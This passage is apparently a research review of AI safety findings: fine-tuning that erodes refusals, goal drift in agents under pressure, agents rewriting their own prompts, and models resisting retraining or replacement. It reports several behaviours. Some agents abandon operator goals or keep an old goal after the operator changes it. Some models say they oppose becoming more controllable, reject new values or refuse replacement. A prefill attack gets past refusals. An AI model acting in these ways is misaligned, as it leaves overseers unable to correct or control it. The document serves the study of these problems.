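Developers can also choose training data that calls for smaller weight changes. Bach and colleagues showed that the harmless instructions calling for the largest weight changes do the most damage. In their tests, Qwen's VISAGE score, which measures the safe region, fell from 78.5 to 65.5 after training on instructions with moderate gradients, and to 48.8 after training on those with the largest. Even the moderate-gradient instructions reduced the safety margin, although the model still refused most harmful requests. A developer who watched only the model's answers could miss how much closer it had moved to the edge of the safe region.

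Across four successive training tasks, choosing moderate examples reduced Qwen's average compliance from 37 to 10 percent and Llama's from 44 to 18 percent, though Llama's results varied widely between stages. Selecting the examples also increased computation by about half. Limiting the size of each weight update was much less effective, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the updates.

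Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, try to restore a model's safety after fine-tuning. They look for a change to the weights that makes harmful answers less likely and barely affects the new task. To find it, they estimate how sharply the task loss curves in each direction and take larger steps in the flatter directions. On Llama 3.1, the repair reduced harmful responses from 25.5 to 3 percent, while the task loss rose only from 1.2 to 1.3. On Qwen, it raised the VISAGE score from 21 to 56. They tested the repair only on models trained with LoRA, where there are few enough weights to estimate the curvature.

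The repaired Llama was still easy to misuse. When an attacker wrote the first four tokens of its reply so that the reply didn't begin with a refusal, the model complied with 63 percent of harmful requests, compared with 78 percent without the repair and 47 percent before fine-tuning. Much of the safety in all three versions seems to depend on how the reply begins.

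## Do language-model agents keep their goals while they work and when they edit themselves?

A language model's behavior can change even while its weights stay fixed. Before each step, an agent built on such a model rereads its context, which consists of its instructions and a record of everything it has seen and done since. As the record grows, it can start to influence the agent more than the instructions do. Clearing the record undoes the change, but the agent may do a lot of damage before anyone clears it.

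### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran the first systematic test of this kind of goal drift. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each step was one quarter, and the agent traded shares using software tools. Its system prompt set a goal, such as maximising profit. The agent then received news stories and emails from the fund's stakeholders in favour of a conflicting goal, such as cutting emissions. None of these messages ordered it to switch.

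The drift score compares each run under pressure with a run without it. If, without pressure, the agent put 80 percent of its available money into stocks that suited its goal, and under pressure it put in 60 percent, the score is 0.2. A negative difference counts as zero, so random variation alone produces a small positive average score. If the percentage were 10 points higher under pressure in half the runs and 10 points lower in the other half, the average score would be 0.05.

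When the prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted much more than that. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit. But a few extra sentences telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal removed nearly all the drift.

Since a clearer prompt helped so much, some of the drift may have come from agents reasonably interpreting unclear instructions. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, for example by pointing out what a pension fund needed. A human fund manager who received many such emails might also conclude that the people she worked for had changed their minds.

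A harder test required the agent to switch goals by itself. Its instructions were to make money until the fund reached a certain size, then sell the profitable but polluting shares and minimise emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted in the second. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. All the models were worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones.

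To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one meaningless token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift rose with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be continuing whatever pattern they found in their record. This explanation is plausible, but most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

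If this is right, the record works like the runner's habit, because each past action makes a similar one more likely. Deleting the record would remove this habit, but not one stored in the model's weights.

### Taking over from a weaker agent

Those four models date from 2024, and newer ones drift much less in the same test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o mini and five newer models to maximise profit, then applied pressure for 30 steps. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted.

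The newer models were less reliable when they continued from another model's mistakes. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the trading test. Models with the same weights and instructions therefore behaved differently depending on the record they were given, which is history dependence within a single task.

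Part of this inherited drift came from agents keeping shares they should have sold. The follow-up study scores the agent's whole portfolio. Suppose an agent inherits $80 million of the wrong shares and puts another $20 million into the right ones. Its drift score is 0.8, although everything it bought served its goal. In the longest test, most models did roughly this. They recognised the right goal and spent new money correctly, but kept the old shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agents to use the whole budget, including money already in shares. Stating that requirement explicitly fixed GPT-5-mini's behaviour in one version of the test.

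An agent can also hold on to a goal for too long. In another experiment, the researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and so did the reasoning version of Claude in most runs. Keeping a goal under pressure from outsiders and giving it up when the operator changes it are separate abilities, so we can learn little about one by testing the other.

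Resisting drift isn't always good. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room where the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from the administration and the deaths of simulated patients pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions, and most returned to them even after inheriting GPT-4o mini's record. They did well by the study's measure, but many people would rather they had treated the sickest patients first.

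### Does anything pull an agent back?

In the trading test, the goal came from the prompt, and the models had no obvious reason to prefer it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also examines values that training probably instilled. It reports that coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. For example, an agent would be more likely to abandon an instruction to log customers' personal data than an instruction to protect it.

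We would expect this if an agent's trained values pull its behaviour towards them during a task. This pull can make the agent easier to manipulate, because anyone who can add a comment to the code can invent a security problem and lead the agent to ignore its instructions. Violations also tended to increase over time, so an agent that follows its instructions in the first hour may not follow them in the tenth.

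*Drift No More?* (2025) claims more generally that drift in long conversations settles at an equilibrium. It measured how far a model's behaviour had diverged at each turn and found that when divergence was high, it tended to fall next. The correlation between divergence at one turn and the change that followed was below −0.7, which the paper interprets as a restoring force.

A correlation that strong is actually a warning sign. Suppose that each turn keeps a fraction m of the previous distance from the average and adds some fresh noise. Over a long, steady series, the correlation is then

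−√((1 − m)/2)

A pull that halves the distance every turn (m = 0.5) gives −0.5, while independent readings (m = 0) give about −0.71. The reported figure is therefore what pure noise around a fixed level would produce. This is some evidence that divergence wasn't growing quickly, but so much noise could hide slow drift. A deliberate disturbance would be a better test.

### Agents that write their own instructions

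An agent that can edit its own system prompt can make a temporary change last, because the new instructions remain after the record is gone. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* tested this with six models, each starting from an empty prompt. A model drafted a new prompt, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted or discarded it. The model could declare itself finished at any point; otherwise, the loop usually ended after 20 versions.

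Each model did three runs under each of three instructions: do whatever it liked, make itself happier, or make itself better. The models could decide for themselves what "happier" and "better" meant.

The table shows how often each model stopped by choice and how many of its drafts it rejected. The last three columns come from a blind audit of the runs in which models tried to improve themselves. For a sample of edits, the model judged which of two answers to the same question was better, one generated under the old prompt and one under the new. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a preference counted only if both verdicts agreed.

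| Model | Runs stopped by choice, out of 9 | Drafts rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

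The models that rejected most of their own drafts always stopped revising. GPT-4o adopted almost every draft it wrote and stopped in only 11 percent of its runs. One of its other runs was extended to 101 versions and still had not stopped.

The instruction also affected how often models stopped. They stopped in 15 of 18 runs when told they could do as they liked, but in 7 of 18 when told to improve themselves. Grok-4 never stopped when told to improve itself, although a technical limit cut those runs short, and it stopped every time under the other two instructions. With three runs per combination, one different outcome would change that combination's rate by 33 percentage points.

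A model that stops editing its prompt has not necessarily reached an attractor. Both Claude models stopped after about three versions on average, so their values had little opportunity to drift. They might also have stopped just as readily at a slightly different prompt. One test would be to delete honesty from the finished prompt, restart the loop and see whether the model restores it, but the study didn't try this.

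Gemini-3 Pro came closer to a cycle. In one run it described itself as the Weaver, then wrote that a tapestry is dead and switched to the Gardener, then wrote that gardening is a burden and switched to the Resonator. These characters kept returning, usually after four or five versions, and each came with a criticism of the one before. A cycle can be an attractor, but one irregular sequence of 20 prompts isn't enough to show that this was one.

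### Did their values survive the editing?

The values of clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model. They were already in the first prompt each model wrote, and they remained even through GPT-4o's 101 versions. A search for words about deception, domination and seizing power found none in all 134 prompts from the runs with no assigned goal.

A count of value words looks less stable. The study tracked four groups of words, for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one group between one version and the next, though a group could return later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost words by shortening its prompts. In one run, the prompt shrank from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro kept swapping words in and out.

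As the first section described, each model leaned only slightly towards its own set of value words. To find out where that leaning came from, the researchers asked five of the models about their values directly, without any editing. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers, though for Grok-4 the gap was only 0.03. This suggests the models were mostly writing down tendencies they already had. We would expect that here because the same trained weights did the editing at every step, whereas an agent that edited its own weights would also change what does the editing.

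### Why stable words are weak evidence of stable conduct

You can't tell from value words alone what an agent will do when its values conflict. Suppose one agent is prompted to be kind but above all honest, and another to be honest but above all kind. Both prompts contain the same value words, yet a novelist who asks whether her dull manuscript is ready for a publisher could get opposite answers.

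The audit suggests that changes in a prompt's wording are not a reliable guide to changes in the agent's conduct. About 30 percent of the distinct words in each new GPT-4o prompt were new, but in 20 comparisons GPT-4o never consistently preferred one answer to the other. GPT-5.1 kept most of its vocabulary between versions, but it consistently preferred one answer in 9 of 16 comparisons after its first edit, and in 6 of those 9 it preferred the older prompt.

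The audit also has a weakness, because each model judged its own answers. If GPT-4o always favoured whichever answer came first, its verdict would flip every time the order was swapped, even if the edits had changed its conduct considerably. Another judge might have noticed a difference. Judging which answer is better can also miss a change in values, because two equally good answers can express different ones.

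Counting words is a crude method. The search for safety words includes "harm", which also matches "harmonize", so a prompt about harmonizing creativity with empathy counts as a safety prompt. The study identified the three common values with a more careful classification by meaning, but this also describes only the text of the prompts.

Much of a model's behavior also comes from its weights, which the prompt doesn't change. Even with an empty prompt, these models answer as their developers trained them to. A model could stay honest after every mention of honesty was removed from its prompt, or become less honest through further training while the prompt still mentioned honesty.

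### Assigned values that agents may revise

Written values can still affect what an agent does. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave programming agents based on Claude Opus 5 a short statement of values and had each agent improve a program over 15 sessions. Some agents got a statement favoring openness to change, with instructions to prefer bold changes to small safe ones, while others got one favoring conservation, with instructions to reuse what had already worked. On one contest problem, about drawing a polygon under certain constraints, the openness agents' programs averaged 1,771 lines and the conservation agents' averaged 395.

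They then repeated the contest problem but let the agents revise their values after each session. The table gives the average final scores over ten runs.

| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent may revise them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

Liang and colleagues also tested two other sets of values and an irrelevant text. Across all six conditions, the gap between the highest and lowest average score shrank from about 60,400 to 20,400. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant.

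The scores of agents that started from opposite values moved towards a common middle. This doesn't show that their values share an attractor, because Liang and colleagues didn't measure the values separately, and two agents can earn similar scores for different reasons.

Their preliminary reading of the revised statements suggests another explanation. The statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the problem, so a general preference for bold changes might have ended up as one line among many tips about polygons. If the original values lost their influence this way, every agent would work more like one with no assigned values, and the scores would move towards the middle row of the table, as they did.

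Giving the agents a new problem, without the tips about the old one, could help distinguish between these explanations. The agents should approach it in similar ways if their values had converged, but differently if the tips had only hidden their original values. Liang and colleagues didn't test the revised statements on other problems.

Self-revision also made the best agents worse. The openness agents started with the most useful values for this problem and lost part of that advantage by revising them. Revision helped the conservation agents, whose starting values were poor.

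Agents can also change more about themselves than their instructions. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes work by Shao and colleagues in which agents became less safe through changes to their weights, memory, tools and working procedures. Training on their own output made them refuse fewer harmful requests, and unsafe habits stored in memory overrode their original restrictions.

### Which changes would models accept?

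One way to look for a preference for keeping good values is to ask models about their own traits. A survey asked 22 models from five companies, including the leading models of late 2025, how much they would want more or less of each of 173 traits, such as "honest", "deceptive" and "slow". The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly opposed) to 5 (strongly in favour).

All the models opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. Most wanted to be more helpful, honest and ethical, but they were lukewarm or hostile towards becoming more controllable, obedient or submissive. If these answers reflect how the models would act, the models would tend to keep good values but not to accept correction, which is a problem if their values are slightly wrong.

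The survey's author also rated how well each trait fitted an aligned AI and compared these ratings with the models' answers. The correlation was between about 0.6 and 0.7 for Anthropic's models and almost zero for Grok 4.1. The author concluded that alignment is a target developers train towards, since a natural attractor should have drawn in Grok too. One reply is that Grok's developer deliberately pushed it away from the usual friendly assistant, and a strong enough push can move a model out of any basin. The survey's results fit both views because it measured each model only once and did not track how any model changed.

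Self-reports like these have serious limits:

- The question was hypothetical, so an answer had no effect on the model.
- Developers train models to give answers people approve of. GPT-4o opposed becoming more manipulative or sycophantic, although it is notorious for flattering its users.
- Some models may have reacted to the sound of a word. Adjusting for how pleasant each word is reduced the correlations by 31 to 77 percent outside the Grok family and made Grok's negative.
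- The ratings were one person's judgement, and they counted a wish for autonomy as misaligned.

### Do models act to keep their values?

As Arike and colleagues note, Ryan Greenblatt and his co-authors showed in 2024 that a language model sometimes tries to prevent changes to its values, even when it isn't prompted to. Later work suggests that this resistance depends on what the model treats as itself.

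Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on plain statements about what "I" refers to. Depending on the version, "I" meant the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The statements expressed no wishes and recommended no actions. Hao and Ho then described a maintainer proposing to replace or delete one of these things, and asked the model whether to approve.

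Models that identified with their preferences became 24 percentage points more likely to reject new preferences, and models that identified with their goal became 8 points more likely to reject a new goal. Models that identified with their model family became at least 17 points less likely to reject a change to their goal or preferences. A developer could therefore make a model more or less protective of its values without training it on any statement about whether values should change. However, the models made these choices in written scenarios, so the results don't show what they would do if they could block a change.

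*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect when models considered their own replacement. Describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the current model reduced resistance by 8.7 points in a standard model and 16.5 points in a reasoning model. This framing could make models easier to update, but the result is about replacement and doesn't show that models would accept new values.

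An agent can also protect its goal without protecting itself. When Hao and Ho proposed shutting down a model and giving its work to an identical copy, models trained to identify with their goal agreed 95 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent before the training. They agreed only 52 percent of the time if the replacement was an unrelated model. Models with these self-conceptions also tended to build a successor as a continuation of themselves when they could shape one. This fits Omohundro's argument that an agent cares about its survival mainly because survival serves its goal. A developer who tested only whether such a model resisted being switched off could easily conclude that it would accept new goals too.
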